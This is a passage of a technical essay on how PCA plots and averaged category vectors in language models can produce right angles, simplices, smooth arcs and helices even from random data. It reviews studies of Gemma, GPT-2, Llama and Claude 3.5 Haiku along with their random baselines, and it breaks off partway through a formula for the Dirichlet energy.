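Adding a vector ℓ to the model's final vector changes the log-odds between two tokens y and z by ℓ · (γ(y) − γ(z)), where γ(y) is the output vector of token y. An "animal" vector should make animal words more probable, but it should not change the odds between "dog" and "eagle", or it would partly be a "mammal" vector. It must therefore have the same inner product with the output vector of every animal word. By a similar argument, its inner product must be the same for all non-animal words, and a suitable choice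 of origin makes that value zero.

Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ so that its squared length equals its inner product with the words in the category. They then consider the step from "animal" to "mammal". Moving along this step changes the odds of mammals against other animals, which the "animal" vector must leave alone. They conclude that, under a suitable inner product,

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

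The vectors of several categories are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Park and colleagues prove that if the model can set the probabilities of the categories freely, the polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four.

### From output vectors to a plot

The theory describes ideal vectors. To look for them in Gemma, Park and colleagues took four steps:

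1. They whitened the output vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the cloud along its principal components until it has a variance of 1 in every direction: g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−½)(γ(y) − average).
2. They collected the words of each category from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by what is a kind of what. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For the animal plots, they used word lists that ChatGPT had generated and they had checked.
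3. They estimated a vector for each category with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words lie far from the origin but close to one another. If the words scatter equally in all directions, the result is simply their average.
4. They projected the whole vocabulary onto the plane or three-dimensional space spanned by a few category vectors, such as those for "animal" and "mammal".

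The labels determine the plane in the last step, so that step is not PCA. PCA on the whole whitened vocabulary would not single out any plane, because whitening gives all 2,048 components the same variance, about 0.05% of the total each.

The animal plots also show the same words that were used to compute their axes. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, pointed out that mammal words must therefore land in the corner for mammals and animals. The reader also noticed that the code apparently removes the part of the "mammal" vector that lies along the "animal" vector before using it as the second axis, which would make the right angle between the axes a product of the plotting method.

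Random vectors show how strong this effect is. Suppose a made-up category consists of 100 random vectors with 2,048 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Each vector has a squared length of about 2,048, and their average has a squared length of about 2,048/100 = 20.5, or a length of about 4.5. Along the direction of this average, each of the 100 vectors has a coordinate of about 4.5, because each makes up a hundredth of the average. Random vectors outside the category have coordinates that average 0 along this direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The plot therefore shows the category as a clear cluster, about 4.5 standard deviations from everything else. For N vectors in d dimensions, the distance is √(d/N) standard deviations.

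PCA would not separate these 100 vectors from the rest, because only the label distinguishes them. A plot like this therefore needs a random baseline even more than a PCA plot does.

### Opposites, nonsense and random output vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran such baselines by applying Park and colleagues' code and settings to three new inputs.

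The first was a set of emotion words, which ChatGPT had sorted into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Because joy and sadness are opposites, Golechha and colleagues expected the joy words to have negative coordinates on the sadness axis. Instead, the joy words clustered around zero, roughly where the animal plots suggest unrelated categories would fall.

The second input was five nonsense categories of about 100 words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These also produced right angles and simplices. For the third, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones, and again found perpendicular vectors and polytopes. They judged all three comparisons from plots and gave no scores. In their abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

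The emotion test is the weakest of the three. In a comment on the critique, Park objected that the test's plane came from the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, so it contained no estimated vector for joy. In later correspondence, Park and colleagues also argued that some contexts make both sad and joyful words more likely, so the two need not point in opposite directions under their inner product. Writers use words for opposite emotions in similar sentences, which is another reason not to expect a negative cosine. The other two tests don't depend on expectations about opposite emotions, because they use nonsense categories and random vectors, which have no semantic hierarchy.

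### Where the right angles come from

Golechha and colleagues explain their results by whitening and high dimension. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the output vectors perpendicular, and the predicted right angles would hold for any categories, however arbitrary. They illustrate this with six tokens, a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and call a by itself a "lant". With perpendicular vectors of length 1 and averages as category vectors,

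blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a

The inner product of the two is 1/3, and the squared length of "blegg" is 3/9 = 1/3. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg". (Golechha and colleagues write the categories as sums, which would make the inner product −2 instead of 0. Averages have the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, and they repair the example.)

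In the formula X = ME, the rows of E are the output vectors, the rows of M are the weights for averaging them, and the rows of X are the category averages. The right angle comes entirely from M. For any category of n words inside a larger one of N words, the inner product of the two averages is n × (1/n) × (1/N) = 1/N. The squared length of the larger category's average is also N × (1/N²) = 1/N, so the step from the larger category's average to the smaller one's is perpendicular to the larger category's average. Park and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix, with "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a category that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

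Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make all of its output vectors perpendicular, but it does make their average squared coordinate 1 along every direction. If the vectors are equally long, the typical cosine between two of them is then 1/√2,048, or 0.022, the same as for random vectors. This holds for any vocabulary, trained or untrained. But it is an average over all pairs, and pairs from the same category are a tiny share of the total, so words within a category can still be much more similar to one another.

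Averaging also favours right angles when the words are not random. If the subcategories divide up all the words of a category, the average of their vectors, weighted by size, is the parent's vector. The steps from the parent to its subcategories therefore have a weighted average of zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. Individual inner products can be positive or negative, but they cannot all have the same sign.

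Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. Each new category adds a corner because, as Golechha and colleagues point out, a random vector in 2,048 dimensions almost never lies inside the polytope formed by other random vectors, unless there are astronomically many of them.

### The paper's own random comparisons

In the same comment, Park agreed that "our original experiments lacked sufficient baselines" and announced a new version with several more. For every WordNet category, the new version reports the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The last column of this table gives the value we'd expect if all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long.

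| Comparison | Cosine in Gemma-2B | Perpendicular word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| True parent | near 0 | 0 |
| Random category as parent | far from 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled output vectors, true parent | near 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled output vectors, separate 70% samples of words | about −0.2 | −0.24 to −0.16 |
| True output vectors, separate 70% samples of words | near 0 | −0.24 to −0.16 |

High dimension also predicts the random-parent result, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimension was not the cause of the right angles. Unrelated vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. If the child's vector c and the random parent's vector p are exactly perpendicular and equally long, the inner product of p with the step c − p is −|p|², and the step is √2 times as long as p. The cosine between p and the step is therefore −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, which is far from 0.

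The comparison with shuffled vectors is more informative. Shuffling assigns each word the output vector of a random other word, so "mammal" and "animal" become nested nonsense categories. The right angles remained, as the algebra of averages predicts. Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer included all the child's words. For perpendicular word vectors, the expected inner product of the two averages is still 1/N, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7N), so the step from parent to child points partly away from the parent. If the child has between a half and a quarter of the parent's words, the cosine is between −0.24 and −0.16, which agrees with the value of about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors.

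With the true output vectors, the cosine stayed near 0, unlike with the nonsense categories. The words of a real category share a component, so any 70% of them give nearly the same average, and sampling error has little effect. The result is therefore good evidence for the shared component, but weaker evidence for a special perpendicular arrangement, because the identity for averages already pushes the cosines towards 0 once the averages are stable.

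The best evidence for the shared component comes from words not used to estimate the vectors. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. After shuffling, the held-out members also scored near 0. Categories with a common parent, such as mammals and birds, had clearly similar vectors in Gemma but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. Results were similar for verbs and for Llama-3-8B.

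Two further results fit both sides of the dispute. Without whitening, the steps were no longer perpendicular to the parents. Park and colleagues see this as support for their choice of inner product, but it would also be expected if whitening produces the right angles. They also added the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the model's final vector. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the change equals an inner product of the added vector with the output vectors, whatever the text, so this experiment measures the same geometry again and provides little evidence about the text that Gemma would write.

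### Size as well as shape

ChatGPT's "random" words were mostly objects and living things, so the nonsense categories may have had something in common. A reader of the critique therefore repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These groups also formed simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, and the clusters in the two-dimensional plot were less distinct.

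This is what we should expect if real categories have a shared component. If N vectors of squared length d have an average cosine of c with one another, the squared length of their average is

d × (1/N + c × (1 − 1/N))

For 100 unrelated words in 2,048 dimensions, c is 0 and the average has a length of 4.5. If c is 0.1, the length is 14.9. Three such categories could form an equilateral triangle in either case, so only the triangle's size would distinguish related words from unrelated ones. An analyst can therefore test a category by comparing the length of its vector with the lengths for many random groups of the same size, or by using held-out words, for which the nonsense signal disappears.

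### A word hierarchy from counting words

The words in a real category share a component, but the shuffles do not show where it comes from. Park and colleagues derive their geometry from what would let a model change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler source, the tendency of related words to appear near each other in the text models learn from.

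They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it. The inner products of its vectors approximate a table of normalised co-occurrence,

M*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P(i) is the overall frequency of word i. The value is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and can rise to 2 for words that meet much more often. Nava and Wyart counted pairs within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia, after removing words outside their vocabulary. On average, M* fell roughly exponentially with the number of edges m between two words in WordNet:

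f(m) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235m)

This gives 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for two words with the same parent, and 0.05 at three edges.

Suppose M* depends only on this distance, and every word above the bottom level has two children. Swapping the two branches below any word then leaves all distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors of M* can be sorted into two kinds. Some have the same value for all words at the same depth. Others are positive on one branch below some word, negative on the other, and zero everywhere else. Any word outside those two branches is equally far from both, so their contributions to it cancel, and the vector stays zero there when multiplied by M*.

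The order of these contrasts follows from the falling values of M*. The table for a contrast between small branches is a corner of the table for larger branches, and enlarging a symmetric table never lowers its largest eigenvalue. The leading contrast therefore separates the broadest branches, and later contrasts separate finer ones. Nava and Wyart call this pattern hierarchical splitting.

In one example, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal". "Plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The eigenvector for the next eigenvalue, 2.71, separates the plant words from the animal words. The splits between flower and tree and between bird and fish both have eigenvalue 1.80, so PCA could return any mixture of the two.

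Nava and Wyart do not centre the vectors of each tree. Standard PCA does, and centring removes most of the first eigenvector, so the split between plants and animals becomes PC1, with 26% of the variance. The next three components explain about 17% each. Two are the finer splits, and the third separates general words from specific ones. A random-branch embedding of the same tree splits in the same order, because its centred inner products also depend on tree distance, but its PC1 explains 54%. For seven fully random words, each component explains 16.7%. A tree built from word counts with this formula is thus closer in its variances to random points than to a random-branch tree, and noise could easily change the order of its finer splits.

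### Global and within-tree shuffles

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word, such as "organism" or "cognition". They built word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia counts, without training a network, and took whitened output vectors from Gemma 2B. For each tree, they compared the leading k eigenvectors of the vectors' actual inner products with the k that the theory predicts. Tied eigenvalues make individual eigenvectors unreliable, so they measured the overlap between the k-dimensional spaces spanned by the two sets. The overlap is 1 if the spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space.

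One of their two baselines, the global shuffle, reassigns vectors among all the words in the vocabulary, so each tree gets the vectors of 15 unrelated words. The word2vec and Gemma vectors both clearly beat this baseline, but a shared topic could be enough for that. If all 15 words had a common component and no further structure, the leading eigenvector would have about the same value for every word, which is similar to the theory's first eigenvector.

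The within-tree shuffle addresses this objection. It keeps the 15 vectors of each tree, with all their inner products and eigenvalues, and randomises only which vector belongs to which word, so a common component stays unchanged. The real vectors still overlapped more with the theory than the shuffled ones did, so the right words were at least partly in the right branches. With smaller trees of seven words, the number of usable roots rose from 21 to 144, and for most of them the real vectors still overlapped more with the theory than the shuffled ones did. The result also held without whitening and with a different formula for how co-occurrence falls with distance.

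The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Output vectors may therefore be a poor guide to how a model represents categories while it processes text. They also leave out any concept that needs more than one token. The method in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) can handle names such as Babe Ruth. It learns a linear map from the representation of the specific concept (Babe Ruth) in an earlier layer to that of the general one (baseball player) in a later layer.

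Beating both shuffles shows that the vectors contain information about the hierarchy, but not how it got there. A random-branch embedding of the WordNet tree would beat them too. The main evidence that the information comes from word statistics is that word2vec-style vectors, which are built from counts alone, show the same splits as Gemma's. Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test to artificial vectors built only from the fitted formula. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, and random parents again gave cosines far from 0. This is weaker evidence than the splits, because averaging makes the right angles easy to reproduce.

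Gemma still learned its hierarchy, since shuffled vectors lack it. But if Nava and Wyart are right, the tendency of related words to appear together is enough to produce that hierarchy, without a special mechanism for handling categories. They did not test this cause directly by retraining a model on text with different co-occurrence counts. The version of RoBERTa trained on scrambled sentences could provide a partial test, but nobody in this debate has reported one. Scrambling word order preserves most of the counts, so under their theory the model should have lost the syntax tree but kept the tree of word meanings.

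## Ordered data: why random walks look like smooth curves

The layers of a model, the checkpoints of a training run and the tokens of a text all come in a fixed order. Researchers often connect the points of a PCA plot in that order to see how the representations change. The resulting line is often a smooth arc that seems to move in one direction, turn and come back. A random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a new random vector, produces the same arc.

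### A tree with no forks

A random walk is the random-branch embedding of a tree that never forks. The parse of "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" is such a tree, so the random-branch panel that Coenen and colleagues drew beside BERT's shows a random walk through eight words. In the formula X = ME, point t is the sum of the first t random vectors. Row t of M therefore starts with t ones and continues with zeros, and the whole table is a triangle of ones. Five points built from the random vectors u, v, w, s and z look like this:

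| Point | Recipe | Row of M | Position in the plot (PC1, PC2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 1 0 0 0 0 | (0.97, 0.44) |
| 2 | u + v | 1 1 0 0 0 | (0.60, −0.17) |
| 3 | u + v + w | 1 1 1 0 0 | (0, −0.54) |
| 4 | u + v + w + s | 1 1 1 1 0 | (−0.60, −0.17) |
| 5 | u + v + w + s + z | 1 1 1 1 1 | (−0.97, 0.44) |

The inner product of two points is the number of vectors they share, and their squared distance is the number of steps between them. PC1 explains 65% of the variance and PC2 18%. On the plot, the walk goes down until point 3, then climbs back to its starting height. This reversal does not occur in the full space, because every step is nearly perpendicular to all the others.

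### Why the components are waves

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the PCA projections of a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps. Over the course of the walk, the projection onto component k follows a cosine wave with k half-waves. Along PC1 the walk moves steadily from one side to the other, along PC2 it goes out and comes back, and each later component adds another reversal.

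The waves come from the inverse of the centred Gram matrix, which is much simpler than the matrix itself and has the same eigenvectors. (Centring leaves the matrix without a true inverse, but it has one for lists of values that average zero.) Given such a list v, with one value per point, the inverse returns for point t

2v(t) − v(t − 1) − v(t + 1)

At the two ends, where one neighbour is missing, it returns only the difference from the other neighbour. A cosine wave is an eigenvector because its values on either side of any point add up to a fixed multiple of the value at that point. The missing neighbours force the wave to be flat at both ends, so only a whole number of half-waves fits. For n points, this gives

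v(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n)

λₖ = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n)))

For small k, λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). The eigenvalues add up to (n² − 1)/6, so as the walk gets longer, the share of component k approaches

6/(π²k²)

PC1 therefore explains 61% of the variance, PC2 15%, PC3 7% and PC4 4%. The first two together explain 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round up to about 80%, and the first twelve explain 95%. (Their printed derivation divides by the total variance before centring, which is about three times too large, but they then rescale the shares to add up to 1 and reach the right formula.)

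Most of the walk's variance lies along a single direction, even though the walk has no preferred direction. By comparison, each principal component of 1,000 independent random points in a very high-dimensional space explains about 0.1% of the variance.

PC1 and PC2 follow cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Plotting PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve, and later pairs give loops that cross themselves. These plots of one wave against another are Lissajous curves.

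Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the theory on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The measured waves generally differed from the predicted ones by less than the width of the plotted line. The theory requires only that the steps average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more directions than there are steps. They don't have to follow a normal distribution or be equally large in every direction. With 1,000 dimensions and a random covariance matrix for the steps, the curves were noisy but still easy to recognise.

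### Walks with a pull, and real training runs

A small change to the recipe connects the random walk to the fully random embedding. At each step, the point first shrinks towards the origin by a fraction α and then adds its random vector:

x(t) = (1 − α)x(t − 1) + new random vector

The ones in the triangular matrix M become powers of 1 − α that shrink with distance from the diagonal. Setting α = 0 gives the plain walk. With α = 1, M is the identity matrix and the points are independent random draws. Physicists call the continuous version an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

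For intermediate values of α, the walk moves away from the origin for roughly 1/(2α) steps, until the pull back toward the origin balances the noise. In a high-dimensional space, it then wanders over a sphere and almost never returns to the origin. In plots of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein could hardly tell a walk with α = 0.0001 from a free walk. The curves visibly deviated at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1.

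Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know what such curves mean in plots of training, where each point is the full set of a network's weights at one step. Other researchers had already noticed that the first two components hold most of the variance of a training path, as they would for a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained two image classifiers, a linear model and ResNet-50, and saved the weights of each during 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which they reduced to 30,000 numbers by random projection before running PCA.

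The variances of ResNet-50's principal components resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift in one direction. Its plotted paths looked almost identical to a random walk's, except that PC1 held more of the variance and the ends of the parabola bent slightly outwards. At first, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk, but by the middle of training it behaved more like a random walk with a pull.

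ResNet-50 was learning, since it went on to classify 71% of its validation images correctly. A smooth arc like a random walk's therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned.

Economists face the same problem with data that drift over time. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 100 independent series, some of which drift without returning to a fixed level. With 100 observations, three components seem to account for 38% of the variance, compared with about 11% for pure noise without drift. After the drift was removed, a standard test correctly found no common factors, provided there were at least 600 observations. The remedy for a plain random walk is simpler. PCA on the steps instead of the positions shows a fully random embedding, without any arc.

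### Smooth and shifted signals

Any sequence in which neighbouring points are similar can produce waves. Suppose each of 1,000 points is the sum of 100 consecutive random vectors, and each new point drops the oldest vector and adds a new one. Two points share fewer vectors the farther apart they are, and none once they are 100 or more places apart. Because their similarity depends only on the gap between them, the leading components are again close to waves. But no component can explain more than about 11% of the variance, compared with 61% for PC1 of a random walk, because the share each component explains depends on how similarity fades with distance.

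Maxwell Shinn called these patterns "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In their commentary on his paper, Dyer and Kording explain that smoothness in time or space is enough to create them, as are small shifts between otherwise identical signals. They add that researchers have known since at least the early 1990s that the principal components of natural images resemble waves, because neighbouring points in an image tend to be alike.

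Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, show in an appendix how shifts create extra components. Suppose every neuron in a recording responds with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. The first component follows the bump and the second follows its slope, so one signal looks like two. If the shifts are typically half the width of the bump, the second component has about a tenth of the first one's variance. Plotted against each other, the two trace a closed loop, although nothing in the data rotates. Kobak and colleagues concluded that two of the components in their own analysis of monkey brain recordings were probably artefacts of this kind. The coordinates of a language model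 could produce the same loop if they all peaked at slightly different layers or token positions.

Geneticists made this error with maps of human genetic variation, where they took wave patterns for traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that these patterns can arise simply because neighbouring populations are genetically similar.

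In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. In a PCA plot, the vectors for these numbers formed a helix in numerical order. They considered whether phantom oscillations could explain the helix.

Kitouni and colleagues first argued that a network predicted almost as well when they kept only a small number of leading components. This shows that the components matter to the network, but a network could also rely on vectors that were merely smooth. Two other observations are stronger evidence. In one plot, even and odd proton numbers separated, although smoothness alone would put each number next to its neighbours. The network's output also depended on the shape that the points formed. When Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the points and lengthened it, all predictions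 of the energy that binds a nucleus shifted by a constant. Widening the helix sharpened the downward curves in those predictions.

### A sampler that seemed to have a destination

In a blog post, *The purposeful drunkard*, Dmitry Vaintrob describes how a random walk misled him. He and Nina Panickssery were studying a network trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. They used a sampler, a program that explores weights near the trained ones by making small, partly random changes. All their large-scale measurements suggested that it was exploring without bias. Then, for fun, they plotted its path on the first two principal components and saw an orderly curve.

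They decided that the sampler must be drifting in a direction their other measurements missed, and Vaintrob warned others who used such samplers. He tried PCA on simulated random walks only later, and found similar curves. In five dimensions the plotted walk still looked random. With 250 points in 25 dimensions it began to look suspiciously regular, and in 500 dimensions it moved steadily from left to right while dipping and rising once. A reader who knew the problem from research on infectious diseases commented that PC1 tends to explain at least 61% of the variance in any number of dimensions. So although a walk in few dimensions looks rougher, PC1 explains no less of its variance.

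Vaintrob has also seen researchers misread curves that follow a model's activations from layer to layer. They inferred two processes, one that builds up with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The first two principal components of a random walk have these same shapes.

Parallel analysis shuffles each column of the data separately and compares the variances of the components before and after. In a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, PC1 explains 61% of the variance before shuffling and about 0.2% after. The test is too easy for ordered data because it only shows that the points are related, which is true of every random walk. A useful baseline for a path has to keep the similarity between successive points.

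### Paths through the layers

If each layer added an independent random vector of the same length to the residual stream, a token's path through the model would be an exact random walk. For Llama-3.1-8B, with its starting vector and 32 layers, PC1 and PC2 of such a walk would explain 61% and 15% of the variance, the same as for a very long walk. Real layer outputs tend to grow in later layers, which stretches the late end of the curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw the reverse in walks with shrinking steps, where the early part formed a long tail.

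In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces, ran thousands of them through a 24-layer GPT-2 model, and recorded the last token's vector after each layer. On three leading directions, the paths of these vectors through the layers formed a tight, curving bundle. Independent random walks would spread apart, so the bundle shows that the layers move the vectors of different texts in similar ways.

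But the bundle is not specific to meaningful language, since sequences of random tokens followed a similar path. A linear classifier could still separate them from real text at every layer. The three plotted directions also omit much of what the model uses. Sarfati and colleagues had to keep about 256 of the 1,024 directions, starting with the leading ones, after each layer to stay close to the original next-token predictions.

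They then modelled the paths as a predictable movement plus noise. To predict the positions at a later layer, they rotated and stretched the whole cloud of texts to match the later cloud's principal directions and its size along each. The remaining errors were close to normally distributed, and their variance grew by about 20% per layer. The predicted and true clouds looked alike, and a linear classifier told them apart with only 46% to 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

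This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The table of positions, with one row per text, can be written as ULAᵀ at the earlier layer and U′L′A′ᵀ at the later layer. The prediction keeps U and replaces the other two factors, which gives UL′A′ᵀ. The predicted and true clouds therefore always have the same spread around the origin in every direction. The spreads would match even if the predicted position of each text were the true position of a different text. The size and distribution of the errors for individual texts are better evidence, because the method does not fix them in advance.

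Sarfati and colleagues also reset all of GPT-2's weights at random. This untrained network moved the texts along straight, nearly parallel lines, and the errors no longer followed the same pattern. When they reset only the last 12 layers, the paths stopped advancing at layer 12 and spread out around that point. These results show that training changes how the layers move the vectors. Sarfati and colleagues did not compare the curves with a plain random walk, which would have shown how much of their shape comes from adding up successive steps. The untrained network cannot replace that comparison because its paths were straight.

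*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar model of drift plus noise to the vectors of successive sentences in a chain of reasoning. It works in a smaller space that captures much of the variance, because the full space has too many dimensions for the analysis. Such a space would not by itself show that reasoning is simple, since even a random walk has 95% of its variance in 12 components.

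### GPT-2's position vectors

The right baseline for the helix that Ning and colleagues found in GPT-2's position vectors depends on how those vectors arise. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions, and these vectors do not add up from one position to the next as the residual stream does from layer to layer. They start training as unrelated random vectors, which would form a shapeless cloud in a PCA plot. The smooth curve is therefore evidence that training made the vectors of neighbouring positions similar. Once they are similar, we should expect PCA to produce waves, so the curved path needs no further explanation.

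In a true helix, two components trace a circle while a third rises steadily. The two circular components must have the same wavelength and about the same variance, with one a quarter of a wave behind the other. In a plain random walk, every component has a different wavelength, and PC1 has four times the variance of PC2. The first three components of a walk form a twisted curve that can look like part of a helix, but they never form a regular coil. Counting the waves in each of GPT-2's components and comparing their variances would distinguish a helix from a random walk more reliably than looking at the plots.

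### Counting characters along a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents much more evidence for another curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model's input is tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

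Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For every character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's layer-2 vectors over all tokens at that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix on the first three components and more complicated on the next three.

The curve and the 95% would be unsurprising even if the model did no counting. A random walk of 150 points has 91% of its variance in six components, and its plot is also a twisting curve. The averages also look tidier than single tokens. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the count from single tokens were typically off by about 5 characters.

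The count vectors do differ from a plain random walk in one way. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are similar again, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing". In a centred random walk, the inner product with a given point falls steadily as the walk moves away from that point and never becomes positive again.

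Gurnee and colleagues reproduced ringing without a model that counts. They made 150 artificial vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them onto five dimensions, which made distant vectors alternately opposed and similar. They regard ringing as the best way to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions. The artificial vectors also work as a baseline, because similarity between neighbours and a shortage of dimensions were enough to produce ringing.

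The evidence that the model uses the curve comes from changing its representations. In one experiment, the researchers deleted the six leading components of the averages at an early layer, which substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a baseline, they deleted a random six-dimensional subspace. This baseline is easy to beat because six random directions out of thousands carry almost none of the variance, but that would not explain why the damage was limited to line breaks.

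A second experiment is more convincing. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count. Doing this at the last two tokens in three early layers changed whether the model started a new line. Changing only the part of the vectors within the six-dimensional space was enough. The model therefore uses the character count represented in this space.

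This does not settle whether the curve's shape matters or only the information it carries. As evidence that the shape matters, Gurnee and colleagues point to the attention heads that detect the end of a line. These heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two curves align when the difference between the count and the width falls in a certain range. Several heads respond to different ranges, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

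*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer through training as it learns to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The counting curve formed during an abrupt change in training, when the model's line-break predictions also became accurate. Deleting the corresponding space had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. A random walk could imitate the final curve, but it would not explain why the damage grew as the curve formed.

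### When a turning point marks a stage

A reader with experience of such plots replied to *The purposeful drunkard* that a Lissajous curve can still contain real information. The reader argued that if training proceeds in stages, PC1 tends to track development rather than elapsed time. PC2 then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint of the training run. Later components would divide the process into smaller parts.

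The evidence in the discussion is thin. The reader reported seeing the pattern in a few systems and had partly worked out a proof, but asked others to take the story "with a grain of salt". Someone else remembered a talk in which PC2 turned at different times in different training runs, apparently when the model began to overfit (fit its training data at the expense of new data). That person believed a second measurement had confirmed the timing but was unsure of the details, and no one in the discussion identified the talk.

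The mathematics of random walks supports part of the argument, because it shows that a turn away from the middle can reveal an uneven pace of change. In a walk with equal steps, PC2 turns exactly halfway through. If the steps in the second half are twice as long as those in the first, PC2 turns at 64% of the elapsed time. That is most of the way from the midpoint to 69%, where the walk reaches half of its total squared step length.

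But the walk in this example has only two step sizes and no stages of learning. A change in the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, could have the same effect. To test whether the turning point marks a stage, researchers can simulate walks with the same step lengths as the real path but random directions, and check whether they turn at the same time. If they do, the turn reflects only the pace of change. If the real path turns at a different time, and the model also gains or loses an ability then, the evidence for a stage is much stronger.

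## Neighbour mixing: how random vectors form grids and rings

Successive points of a random walk are similar because they share most of their steps. Mixing points with one another also makes them similar. If each item's vector in a network is mixed with its neighbours' vectors, a PCA plot can reproduce the shape of the network, even when the original vectors are random. This may explain a much-discussed experiment in which a language model's representations seemed to form a map of a small invented world as the model read about it.

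### A grid hidden in a list of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. (This is not the Park who studied word categories.) They took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to the word above, below, left or right, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words. The list doesn't mention the grid, but each word in it is a grid neighbour of the one before. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to the last word's neighbours when predicting the next word.

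At each stage of the text, they averaged each word's vectors over the most recent 50 tokens and ran PCA on the 16 class means. After enough text, the class means at layer 26 formed the hidden grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. Other prompts produced rings and honeycombs. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, consistent with their similar meanings, but on opposite sides at layer 26, consistent with their positions in the hidden ring.

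To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i,j) |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

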